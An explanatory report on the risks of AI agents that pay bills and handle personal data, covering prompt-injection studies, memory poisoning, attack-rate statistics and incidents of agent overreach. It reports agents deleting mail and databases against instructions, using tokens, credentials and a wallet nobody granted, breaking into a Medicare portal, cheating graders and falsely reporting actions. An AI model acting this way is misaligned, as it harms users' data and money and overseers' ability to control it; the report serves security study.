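New terms don't help a bank detect an agent or give customers a safer way to let one pay a bill. Someone determined to use an agent for payments can still share a password, and an agent running in the customer's own browser, on their usual computer, will be especially hard to detect. Blocking may therefore stop cautious customers from using agents while the least cautious continue with the riskiest kind of access. A token that allowed limited payments would give both groups a better option.

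### Do agents need access to everything?

Banks worry about what an agent can do inside an account, while Meredith Whittaker, president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, worries more about what it can see across many apps. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2025, she described asking an agent to find a concert, book tickets, put the date in a calendar and tell some friends. To do this, the agent would need to control the browser, use a credit card, open the calendar and send messages. Whittaker argued that it would then have near-total access to the device. She added that the data would almost certainly go to a company's servers in readable form, because the models are too large to run on a phone.

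A phone's operating system normally gives each app its own storage, so a game can't open the banking app's files or read private messages. This separation limits the damage a malicious app can do. An agent that works across apps has to cross these boundaries. Whittaker called this breaking the "blood-brain barrier" between apps and the operating system.

The messaging app Signal encrypts a message on the sender's device and decrypts it on the recipient's, so neither Signal nor anyone in between can read it. But the text has to appear unencrypted on the recipient's screen, and an agent that can see the screen can copy it without breaking the encryption. This also exposes everyone else in the conversation, who may not know that the agent exists. In a group of ten, one person's agent could send the other nine people's messages to a company they have never dealt with.

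Signal has already responded to a similar problem with Microsoft's Recall, a Windows feature that regularly takes screenshots so that users can search for things they saw earlier. In May 2025, Signal began blocking these screenshots of its Windows app by default. It used a setting meant to stop people copying films, because Microsoft gave developers no proper way to exclude an app. Signal warned that the block could interfere with screen readers and other accessibility tools, and let users turn it off. Disabled people may be among those who gain most from agents, so closing apps to software that reads the screen could harm them more than most people.

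Whittaker's argument applies best to a general assistant that is built into the operating system or works through the screen, and less well to agents with one job. An agent could arrange the concert with narrower permissions: a token that lets it add calendar entries but not read existing ones, a card with a spending limit, and a draft message for the user to send. None of this requires reading old conversations. But many providers don't offer permissions that narrow, and it is quicker for a developer to ask for everything once than to build a separate connection for each service.

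Narrow permissions also don't fully resolve her objection. Once an agent has read a medical appointment from the calendar and a bill from the inbox, both are in the text its model works from. The agent has then combined data from two apps that the phone kept apart, even if each permission was reasonable when the user granted it.

If the model ran on the device, private data would no longer have to reach the AI company's servers. Apple's Private Cloud Compute is a compromise that sends harder requests to servers Apple says it has designed so that it can't see or keep the data. But a model that fits on a phone is much weaker than the models that score highest on tests of agents, and even a local agent crosses the boundaries between apps. Although Microsoft's Recall ran locally, security researchers showed in 2024 that malicious software on the same computer could copy an early version's whole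 record of the user's activity. Microsoft then delayed Recall, encrypted the record and made the feature optional.

Signal wants operating systems to let developers declare their apps off limits to agents. This is well justified for a messaging app, because the person who installed the agent can't consent for everyone they talk to. The data and money in a bank account, however, mostly concern the customer, and a bank could use the same opt-out to keep deposits that earn little interest. Always letting developers decide would protect privacy in messaging apps but could restrict bank customers' choices.

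### Payment systems built for agents

For purchases, the card networks and Google have tried to let agents pay without customers sharing their passwords or banks blocking the agents outright. Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay, both announced in April 2025, replace the card number with a substitute tied to a particular agent. The cardholder approves the agent and sets conditions such as a spending limit. The network can then check a purchase against those conditions, and the issuing bank can see that an agent made it. If something goes wrong, the cardholder can cancel the substitute and keep the card.

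Another approach is to limit the money an agent can reach. The trading app Robinhood offers separately funded accounts for agents, with spending limits and a switch that shuts the agent off, according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. The customer bears any loss but knows in advance how large it could be.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, known as AP2, concentrates on proof. It uses mandates, which are digital records of what the user has agreed to. The user signs each one with a cryptographic key, and any later change to the record makes the signature invalid. When the user is present, a purchase takes three mandates:

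1. The intent mandate records what the user wants to buy, such as outdoor basketball shoes.
2. The cart mandate records the chosen item, the final price and the delivery details, which the user reviews.
3. The payment mandate authorises the transfer, and the seller's payment processor checks the signature before taking the money.

If the seller later raises the price or the user denies having agreed, the mandates can settle the dispute. AP2 also lets users sign conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, so that the agent can complete a matching purchase while they are away.

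Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026), in *Whispers of Wealth*, tested whether an attacker could interfere before the user signs anything. They built a shopping system on AP2 with four agents, all using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and asked it for outdoor basketball shoes. In ten ordinary trials, it never ranked an irrelevant product first. They then hid an instruction in one product's description telling the agent to rank that product first, a simple case of prompt injection. The product came first in all of another ten trials. In six of them, the choice clearly contradicted the shopper's request, such as a preferred brand. In the other four, the product was close enough to the request that the effect was harder to prove.

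The agent built the order from a corrupted ranking. The attack broke no signature and changed no mandate, so the protocol would have protected this order exactly as it protects a good one. Similarly, a signed mandate for the electricity bill can prove that the customer authorised a $140 payment to a certain account, even if the agent copied the account number from a fake invoice.

In a second attack, someone posing as an ordinary shopper tried to get the system to reveal another customer's stored details. The system revealed them in two of ten trials and made partial attempts to do so in three more. In a typical failure, it accepted the attacker's claimed identity and fetched the data without checking again. The fault lies as much in the test system's access controls as in AP2, and ordinary software could prevent it by checking the user's identity before releasing any data.

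These rates are weak evidence about current shopping agents. Debi and colleagues tested one request on one model, which newer ones have since overtaken, and added no defences against injection. They also ran only ten trials, and an attack that worked 80% of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about one experiment in nine. They counted rankings rather than completed purchases, and in the version they tested, the shopper still had to approve the cart. Someone who wanted a particular brand might have noticed the wrong shoes. If the shopper had signed conditions in advance, no one would check the cart, and any pair under the maximum price could go through.

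Debi and colleagues recommend filtering what the agent reads and having separate software check sensitive actions. Companies face the same problem when they audit agents that make payments. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, an association for IT auditors, told Daly that auditors usually test individual steps, such as whether a payment matches its authorisation. With agents, he said, they also have to test the whole sequence of steps, including paths nobody expected. An auditor who checked only the signatures in the shoe experiment would have found nothing wrong.

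## Hidden instructions in the material an agent reads

The sentence hidden in the shoe listing worked because a language model receives everything, from the user's request to a stranger's email, as one sequence of text. Markers show where each part begins, and developers train models to give the user's words more weight than a web page's. But this is a learned tendency that nothing in the software enforces, and wording the training didn't cover can get around it.

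Older software had a similar weakness. Attackers typed database commands into web forms, and badly written sites ran them. Developers fixed this by sending the command and the form's contents to the database separately, so the contents could never run as a command. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, says he named prompt injection after this attack, known as SQL injection, because both mix trusted and untrusted text. Nobody has found a way to separate the two as cleanly inside a language model.

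An agent that ignored every instruction in its emails couldn't pay an electricity bill, which includes instructions to pay a certain sum into a certain account by a certain date. The agent has to act on some of what it reads and disregard the rest.

### Three conditions for stealing data

Willison argues that an attacker can easily steal data through an agent that can access private data, read text the attacker could have written, and send information out. Removing any one of these three abilities prevents this kind of theft.

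A mailbox connection can supply all three, because the inbox holds private messages, anyone can write to it, and the agent may be able to send replies. Less obviously, loading a web page or an image can also send data out, because the address that the software requests can contain it. Waghmare and Sufi's rule therefore treated a visit to a web page as a possible disclosure.

By June 2025, Willison had collected examples of these attacks on more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Google's NotebookLM. The companies promptly fixed almost all of the flaws, usually by blocking the route by which stolen data could leave. A company can do this for its own product, but it can't protect someone who gives one agent a mail tool from one supplier and a browsing tool from another, because each tool may be safe alone and only the user knows that the agent has both.

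Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in most of the office trials, met all three conditions. In January 2025, the security firm Aim Labs told Microsoft about a flaw, now known as EchoLeak, that let an outsider extract an organisation's data by sending a single email. Reddy and Gujral reconstruct the attack in *EchoLeak* (2025). When Copilot took in the email along with the user's data, text in the email could lead it to place private information in a web address, which the software then requested without the user clicking on anything.

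The attack got past all of Microsoft's defences, including a detector for injections, a filter that removed outside links from Copilot's answers, and a rule that let Copilot load content only from approved sites. The rule failed because the approved sites included a Microsoft service that would fetch the outside address itself. A list of approved destinations, which Waghmare and Sufi also rely on, therefore protects data only if every destination on it handles the data safely.

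EchoLeak was a serious flaw that probably harmed nobody. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) gives its severity as 9.3 out of 10 but reports no evidence that criminals had used it. Customers didn't need to install anything to get the fix, and Willison noted in June that it had reached users. Organisations using Copilot had still been exposed for months to a flaw that their staff could not see or repair.

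Willison's three conditions cover data theft, but an agent with a bank login can do harm without meeting all three. The shoe listing changed a purchase without any private data leaving the system, and a false invoice could misdirect a payment in the same way. Blocking the agent's outgoing mail would protect the customer's letters but would not prevent it from sending money to the wrong account.

### Requests that look legitimate

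Many defences look for instructions hidden where only information should be. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue that this misses a growing part of the problem. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the head of department has approved it. The risk depends on whether the approval is real, but the email's wording is ordinary and would be the same either way.

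Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian describe such cases using contextual integrity, Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 theory of privacy. Under this theory, whether a flow of information is proper depends on the norms of the setting. A patient expects a doctor to share test results with a specialist but not with an employer. Nissenbaum describes each flow by its sender, its receiver, the person it concerns, the type of information and the terms on which it may pass, such as consent or a legal duty. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian apply the same five features to an agent's actions. In this framework, an attacker succeeds by falsifying one of them, for example by inventing a permission that would make the action proper if it were real.

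They tested this with 4,200 pairs of business emails written by a language model. The emails in each pair differed in one clause. In one email, the clause claimed that the recipient's assistant already had permission to reply. In the other, it said something neutral, such as that an automated reply would be fine. Neither email contained the phrases that often give injections away, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions.

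Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian report that two versions of Prompt Guard, Meta's injection detector, got AUROCs of 0.43 and 0.59 on the emails. AUROC here is the chance that the detector gives a higher score to a randomly chosen email with the claim than to a randomly chosen neutral one. A perfect detector gets 1, and random guessing gets 0.5.

Those scores are less bad than they look, because the detectors saw the email without the user's instructions. A claim of permission is false only if the user never gave it, so no filter that sees only incoming mail could have told whether the claim was true. The result shows that such filters don't cover this kind of attack, but it doesn't measure how well they catch cruder ones.

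Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian gave the emails to agents that could see the user's instructions. The user had asked only for a summary, so the agents should not have replied to any of the emails. An agent using Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, replied to 54.0% of the emails that claimed permission and 49.8% of those that didn't. The claim added only about four percentage points, so most of the unauthorised replies came from a broader failure to stick to the task.

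SecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against injections, did worse, at 88.2% and 85.1%. It was also worse at reporting attacks, which matters because an owner who never hears about failed attacks has no reason to take precautions against the next one. In another test, the user asked the agents to flag suspicious emails, and the agents received 4,300 injections written by people. Neither agent sent any mail, but the original model flagged 89.8% of the injections and SecAlign flagged 54.6%. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suspect that training a model to disengage from outside text also makes it less able to report on that text.

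When an email assistant used a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the fixed emails made it wrongly send mail in only 0.67% of cases. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian then let an attacker, also using Sonnet 4.6, revise its emails. After each failure, another model assessed the assistant's response and suggested changes. The attacker had three separate runs of up to 15 emails for each of 150 scenarios. It succeeded in 96.7% of the scenarios, and its first email was enough in 61.4% of cases.

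Most often, the attacker forged an earlier message from the user, and the assistant treated it as the user's permission. The most effective emails also worked on other companies' models without further changes. Of these, 92.6% worked on Gemini 3 Pro and 63.3% on GPT-5.4, the most resistant of the three models tested. Arguments without forged evidence, such as a warning that delay would hurt the user, rarely worked on Sonnet 4.6. Their success rate was 79.0% against GPT-5.2, though some of those emails broke the experiment's rules by claiming the user's consent.

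The set-up favoured the attacker, who could read the assistant's standing instructions. These told the assistant to act directly, without asking the user first. Any sent email counted as a success, even a harmless confirmation. The 96.7% therefore does not estimate how often a stranger could steal from a mailbox. It is good evidence that a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks can be a very poor guide to how often an attacker who can revise them would succeed.

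Users can prevent some of this by stating limits. In another 100 scenarios, a colleague's email contained a request the user had authorised and an unauthorised request to write to someone outside the organisation. GPT-5.2 wrote to the outsider in 65% of scenarios, GPT-5.4 in 34% and Sonnet 4.6 in 6%. When the user had said that outside messages needed their approval, the rate fell to 12% for GPT-5.2 and to zero for the other two. The drawback is that routine replies to outsiders also have to wait for approval.

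### Can a fixed rule stop every attack?

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think this drawback is unavoidable. Their argument concerns cases where the agent can't tell an honest request from a dishonest one. They state it informally and then prove it for a simplified model.

Electricity companies sometimes email customers to announce a new bank account, and fraudsters send the same announcement. If the genuine and fake emails give an agent exactly the same information, it must pay the new account with the same probability, p, in both cases. It therefore pays the fraudster with probability p when the email is fake, and fails to pay the company with probability 1 − p when it is genuine. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50% or more. A more capable model has the same limit, because it has no information that distinguishes the two cases.

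The proof is sound but conditional, as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian acknowledge. It doesn't establish that such indistinguishable pairs arise in every use of an agent. The "always" in their title depends on a further judgement that these pairs will become common as agents gain independence.

One error is also usually more harmful than the other. Suppose paying the fake account would lose the household $1,000, while holding back a genuine payment costs $5 because someone has to deal with it by hand. The agent should then hold back whenever more than about one in 200 such emails is fake. It will block many honest requests, as the argument implies, but the household will be better off. The dilemma is much harder when refusal could also do serious harm, as when a clinic's agent receives an urgent request for a patient's records from a hospital it has never dealt with.

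Being able to check the claim through another channel changes the problem most. The customer could ring the electricity company on the number printed on an old bill. If the check is reliable, the agent no longer has the same information in both cases, and the proof doesn't apply. An agent can make some checks itself, such as comparing the account number with last month's. That comparison would show that the number had changed, but not whether the company had changed it.

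Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian reply that each kind of check covers only some claims, while attackers can keep inventing new claims. For example, a digital signature can prove who sent an email but not that the department head approved the refund. This objection is fair for an assistant that handles whatever arrives, but weaker for an agent that only pays bills, because a few checks on the payee, the account and the amount would cover most of the claims that matter.

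*SEA* (He, Han et al., November 2026) provides some evidence on how much checking helps. The benchmark gives an agent control of simulated apps for payments, shopping, messaging and other daily business. An attacker, played by GPT-5.4, poses as someone the user might trust and tries to obtain money or passwords over a long conversation. The attacker can only send messages and has no other access to the device. There are 320 tasks, half in Chinese and half in English, at four levels of difficulty. At the two easier levels, the agent can check the attacker's story, for example by calling a relative who will truthfully deny it. At the third level nobody is available to ask, and at the hardest, accomplices answer and confirm the lie.

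Attacks succeeded much more often once checking became impossible. He and colleagues conclude that having a way to check is the main defence. But the attacker also knows far more about the user at that level, so some of the increase may come from more convincing lies.

Agents seldom used the checks available to them. On the Chinese tasks, the 11 models verified an average of about 14.5% of the claims they could have checked, and none verified as many as 32%. DeepSeek-v4 checked most often but still gave up money or data in 75.0% of tasks. GPT-6 checked only 13.8% of claims but gave up money or data least often, in 16.9% of tasks, which He and colleagues attribute to general caution.

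Cautious agents also refuse legitimate requests, as the impossibility argument predicts. GPT-5.4 was nearly as resistant as GPT-6, with 18.1% of attacks succeeding, but in a separate test it refused 45.0% of legitimate requests. It could have confirmed that those requests were legitimate but didn't check, so better agents could avoid these refusals.

Training seems to help. He et al. rewarded a small open model, Qwen3-8B, for making checks and resisting pressure during simulated attacks. The attack success rate on the Chinese tasks fell from 84.3% to 38.8%, which is still far too high for an agent with a bank login. The trained model completed 87.5% of legitimate requests, usually after checking them, and wrongly refused 5.0%.

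The agents' reports were also unreliable. Some, for example, claimed to have called the police when they had not. Claude Opus 4.6 made 195 unfounded claims of this general kind across the 160 Chinese tasks, so its owner would need to check its reports against the record of its actions to know what it had done.

### False notes in an agent's memory

The attacks described so far affect only the task the agent is doing when it reads the attacker's text. But many agents also have persistent memory, meaning notes and settings that they save and reload in later sessions. If an attacker's message adds a false note to that memory, the note can influence a task weeks later.

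Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested this on OpenClaw, a popular agent that runs on its owner's computer with full access to the system. They connected a live installation to Gmail, the computer's files and Stripe, a card payment service, which was in test mode so that no real money moved. The 12 scenarios included emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding all recent customers and permanently deleting mail. They counted an attack as successful only if the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

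In each scenario, Wang, Tu and colleagues tried the harmful request with the agent's stored files intact. They then repeated it after altering one of three things: the facts the agent remembers, the profile and rules that shape its behaviour, or its skills, which are add-on instructions and programs. The table gives the attack success rates they found.

| Stored files | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Average |
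|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 10.0% | 25.0% | 26.7% | 36.7% | 24.6% |
| False facts | 44.2% | 80.8% | 89.2% | 83.3% | 74.4% |
| Altered profile or rules | 33.1% | 63.1% | 85.4% | 75.4% | 64.3% |
| Malicious skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 88.5% | 71.5% | 68.3% |

The refund scenario shows why false facts work so well. With its files unaltered, the agent treated a batch of refunds as a major financial step and asked the owner to confirm. After it had stored a false note that the owner routinely made such refunds, it issued them without asking. The agent was still cautious about unusual payments, but the note made these refunds look normal.

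Malicious skills are a different problem, because a skill may include code that the computer runs without the model reading it, and a more discerning model can't catch what it doesn't read. Attacks placed in a skill's written description worked on Opus 4.6 in only 3.3% of cases, while those placed in the code worked every time.

These rates apply to an attacker who already has a foothold. The researchers prompted the agent to store the false notes and installed the malicious skills themselves, and they didn't measure how often a stranger's email would achieve the same. They also tested only one product, and newer models may do better. But between 87.5% and 100% of attempts to plant a false fact succeeded, depending on the model.

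Wang, Tu and colleagues then told the agents to wait for the owner's approval before changing their notes or profile. The success rate of attempts to plant something harmful fell from 87.0% to 5.0%. The success rate of useful updates, such as saving a contact's details, fell from 100% to 13.2% at best, and to about 1% or less on two of the models. The agents held back nearly all updates because they couldn't tell useful ones from harmful ones.

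Wang, Tu and colleagues see this as a basic conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. That seems too strong, since the agent can ask its owner for approval before writing something down. The owner knows whether they make batch refunds, so they can supply the check that the agent lacks. The owner loses some convenience, and how much depends on how often the agent asks.

### How often attacks succeed now

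Developers now publish attack rates in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. Recent rates for Anthropic's Claude models are much lower than most of those above. VentureBeat covered the February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covered the July card for Opus 5.

| Model and setting | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
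| Opus 4.6, restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its screen | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same | 200 | 78.6% |
| The same, with added safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Opus 5, the same test | 15 | 2.0% |
| Opus 5, browser agent in 129 scenarios | Not given | 0% |

In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reported similar or better results than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test it included, but warned that the model was more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic has since released Claude Fable 5.2.

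In the coding environment, none of 200 attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded, but more than one in six succeeded when the same model was operating a screen. An attack rate therefore means little without the setting. For a household, the relevant figures are those for browsers and screens.

A result of 0% also doesn't rule out a small risk. If each of the 129 browser scenarios had involved one attempt, an agent that fell for 2% of such attacks would have had about a 7% chance of resisting all of them.

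An attack that rarely works can still be a serious risk, because attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. Willison complains that vendors boast of catching 95% of attacks, which he calls a failing grade in web security. At that rate, an attacker has a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts.

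Real attempts aren't fully independent. At 17.8% per attempt, the formula gives near-certain success within 200 attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%. Some situations probably resist every variation an attacker tries, while others can be exploited quickly. The formula therefore overstates the danger of repeated attempts on one target. Even so, repetition more than quadrupled the success rate, which was still above 50% with the safeguards in place.

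By the same rough calculation, the 2.0% attack success rate against Opus 5 after 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt. An attacker who made one attempt of that quality every day for a year would have about a 39% chance of succeeding at least once, or somewhat less if attacks never succeed in some situations. Few households are likely to face a skilled attempt every day, but a company whose agent reads mail from thousands of strangers might, and each email costs the attacker almost nothing.

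The published rates also cover only injections, which are just part of what an attacker can send. He and colleagues ran their conversations a second time with hidden instructions added. The attack success rate rose from 16.9% to 42.5% for GPT-6 and from 18.1% to 68.8% for GPT-5.4. For Opus 4.6, it fell from 35.0% with a plain lie to 15.6% with a lie and an injection together, apparently because the model became more cautious when it detected the injection. Ten of the models were also tested on English tasks, where between 38.8% and 94.4% of attacks succeeded. GPT-5.4's rate was 43.1% on these tasks, up from 18.1%.

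The Decoder reports that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. The figures for Opus 5 suggest that developers can make it rare, at least in the settings they test. But a forged electricity bill doesn't need an injection, since a request for payment is normal in any bill. An agent with a perfect score on injection tests could still pay the forged bill unless something outside the email confirms the account number or limits where the money can go.

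## Mistakes and overreach when nobody is attacking

Agents also cause losses when everyone they deal with is honest. The cause can be a mistake, overreach (doing more than anyone authorised), or both.

### An inbox cleared against instructions

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, works on making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she tried OpenClaw, the agent in Wang, Tu and colleagues' memory experiments, on her real inbox. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that it had handled a test inbox well for weeks and gained her trust on small tasks. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". The agent deleted more than 200 emails without asking, as Çıtak reported in *Meta head Summer Yue loses 200+ emails to rogue OpenClaw agent* (2026).

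Yue, quoted in Willison (2026), explains that the real inbox was so large that it triggered "compaction". A language model can work from only a limited amount of text at a time, and every email the agent opens adds to that text. When the text gets too long, the agent's software replaces the older parts with a summary. Yue's instruction to wait was in one of those older parts, and the summary left it out. The agent still had the job of clearing the inbox, and proceeded without waiting.

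Yue's screenshots show that she asked the agent what it was doing at 6:00 pm, told it "Do not do that" at 6:01, and told it to stop at 6:02 and again, in capitals, at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands, including one to move everything older than 15 February to the trash unless it was on a list of mail to keep. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the computer and shut the agent down there.

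Readers later told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in stop command, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*. Sending only the word "stop" triggers it. All of her messages contained other words, so the model probably received them as more text to interpret, along with the emails and the summary. Someone panicking while an agent deletes their mail is unlikely to remember the exact wording.

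The explanation comes from Yue and the agent, and agents' accounts of their own actions can be unreliable, as He and colleagues found. But the explanation fits the order of events, and many people have seen a chatbot forget the start of a long conversation. The extent of the damage is less clear. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that the agent "attempted to delete" emails, while the Daily Star says it trashed or archived hundreds. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so Yue may have been able to recover most of them. On Waghmare and Sufi's scale, the deletions would then count as restorable, provided the owner notices in time.

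The weeks of success on the test inbox were weak evidence that the real one would be safe. As with a clean score on an injection test, a short run without failures doesn't rule out a modest risk. The real inbox was also much bigger than the test one, and its size caused the failure. Similarly, an agent might pay a household's bills correctly for months and then fail in the month the family moves house, when two electricity companies are writing to them at once.

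Afterwards, the agent saved Yue's rule to its persistent memory, which it reloads after compaction. The agent is now less likely to lose the rule, but the rule is still text that the model may not follow. If the software had blocked all deletions until Yue approved them, losing the instruction would not have mattered, though approval prompts only help if people read them carefully.

### Databases deleted at work

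In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software industry community SaaStr, was building an application with a coding agent from the company Replit. He had told the agent to freeze the code and change nothing without his permission. It still deleted the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent then told him that he could not restore the data, but he tried and succeeded.

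The agent's false advice could have been more harmful than the deletion, since someone who believed it might have given up on data they could recover. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised, and the company began separating the database that an agent uses for development from the one that holds customers' records. The separation protects the live data even if an agent ignores an instruction not to change it.

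A similar accident happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its founder, Jer Crane, published an account of it. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a test system when it had a problem with a credential. It looked for a way around the problem, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume in nine seconds. The agent assumed this would affect only the test system, but the volume held the company's live data and its backups. Car rental firms had to serve customers without their recent bookings until the hosting company recovered the data.

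The agent was mistaken about what the volume contained, and it overreached by using a token nobody had given it for this task. The damage also depended on two human decisions. Crane's company had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete data, and the backups were stored in the same place as the original. A token limited to that purpose would have prevented the deletion, and a separate backup would have made it much less serious.

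Agents can also overreach without breaking anything. In another case from 2026, a user asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to keep a data-processing job running on a remote machine. The job could not read its files, so the agent searched the user's own computer for saved credentials and copied them to the remote machine. The user had not authorised this, though it served their goal and they might have agreed to it. Each extra copy of a credential also gives a thief another place to find it.

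### How small errors add up

Mitchell and colleagues warned that errors compound when an agent takes many steps without a check. In the simplest model, each step succeeds independently with the same probability r and the agent never repairs an error, so a task of n steps succeeds with probability rⁿ.

| Steps in the task | Success at 99% per step | Success at 99.9% per step |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 97.0% | 99.7% |
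| 12 | 88.6% | 98.8% |
| 50 | 60.5% | 95.1% |
| 200 | 13.4% | 81.9% |

The first two rows match the range of median session lengths in Wang, Alam and colleagues' experiment. If a household has ten bills a month and each takes 12 steps, about one bill a month goes wrong at 99% reliability per step. At 99.9%, one or two go wrong a year. A small improvement in reliability per step therefore makes a large difference over a year of use.

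The assumption that errors are independent often fails. Agents also repair some of their errors, for example by trying again when a page doesn't load. If an agent with 99% reliability per step caught and fixed half of its errors, its success rate on the 50-step task would rise from about 60% to 78%.

Errors also tend to cluster. For example, a badly designed website may confuse an agent at every step, while a simple one causes no trouble. If agents still get 99% of steps right on the same average, the share of 50-step tasks that succeed could range from 50%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in the same 1% of tasks. The 60% in the table is near the bottom of this range, so the simple formula probably exaggerates how many tasks fail. But when errors cluster, the failed tasks contain more of them.

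On the other hand, reliability can fall as a task goes on. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of steps right for the first 40 steps, but only 95% for the last ten because compaction has removed part of its instructions. It will finish about 58% of its tasks correctly. Someone who tested it on 40-step tasks would see a 96% success rate and, like Yue, have no warning of the drop.

Sometimes a single early error determines the outcome. If the agent copies the wrong account number from an email, the money goes to the wrong account even if the other 11 steps in its record are correct.

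The formula also counts all failures equally. Most failed steps only need a retry, and an agent that gives up on a bill and tells the customer has failed without losing any money. A 40% failure rate on long tasks would annoy someone using an agent to compare hotels. For payments, the important number is how often a failure goes unnoticed until the money has gone, which depends on the task and the agent's access as well as on the model.

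### The Medicare breach

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent overreached in a case involving the Australian government. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, the country's universal health insurance scheme, publishes Medicare statistics on a website. OpenAI's research team had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine. The agent was an internal model, and OpenAI said it lacked the safeguards of the company's public products, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

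Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. The agent, which nobody had asked to break into anything, first tried to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare and failed. It then got past the access controls on the Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

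| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI has documented the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia mailbox meant for security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
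| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, has made it public |

OpenAI said in its email that the agent had read parts of the portal's internal program files and settings, listed its files, and created and read back a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records, personal information or credentials, deleted any data or kept a way to regain access. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the portal holds non-sensitive information and that the government had found no sign of a wider compromise but was still investigating.

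Finding no evidence of a loss does not prove that none occurred. But an agent's software normally records each command the agent gives, so OpenAI probably had more information than investigators do after a human break-in. The direct harm seems to have been small. The test file still matters because it showed that the agent could write to the server as well as read from it.

OpenAI took about 54 days to find and document the breach and another 29 to tell Services Australia. The first delay had a technical reason, since OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, but the second is harder to excuse. *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'* (Kobie, 2026) reports that Albanese called both the delay and the use of a public mailbox unacceptable. Staff at Services Australia then took more than a day to see the email and four more to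 confirm the problem.

OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, as Pearlman reported in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). The breach has strengthened the government's case for the AI safety law it plans to introduce in 2027.

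Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, told Coker that if a lab with OpenAI's resources can't see what its own agent is doing in real time, other organisations should assume they can't either unless they install dedicated monitoring. Households are in an even weaker position because, although they may notice a missing payment on a bank statement, they have nobody to search the agent's records for a file it should not have opened.

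### What OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on 16 September 2026, along with six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour. By mid-October it had published 19 reports (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026). Most of the incidents happened in May or June, and OpenAI discovered or disclosed them months later.

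In two of the cases of overreach, the models wrote out their reasoning as they worked. In one, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. Its reasoning included repeated doubts about whether this was ethical. In the other, on 26 June, a model in the GPT-5.6 Sol family found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used the funds to make a payment to complete a task. Its reasoning considered whether it had permission, then described the funds as "effectively abandoned" because anyone could have taken them.

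In both cases the model raised the right question but found a reason to carry on, so better knowledge of the rules would not have helped. The second case also resembles what a household might fear, such as an agent finding a saved card in a relative's account and using it to pay an overdue bill.

Forlini cites the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's explanation of a more serious case. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, the AI company where Mitchell and colleagues work, to do better on a cybersecurity test. Developers train agents partly by rewarding them when an automated grader scores their result highly. If the grader doesn't detect cheating, the agent is still rewarded and becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital bed case gives this explanation some support, since the automated grader did not consistently mark the model down for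 what it had done. OpenAI says it has since improved its grading and cut models off from the live internet during training and evaluation.

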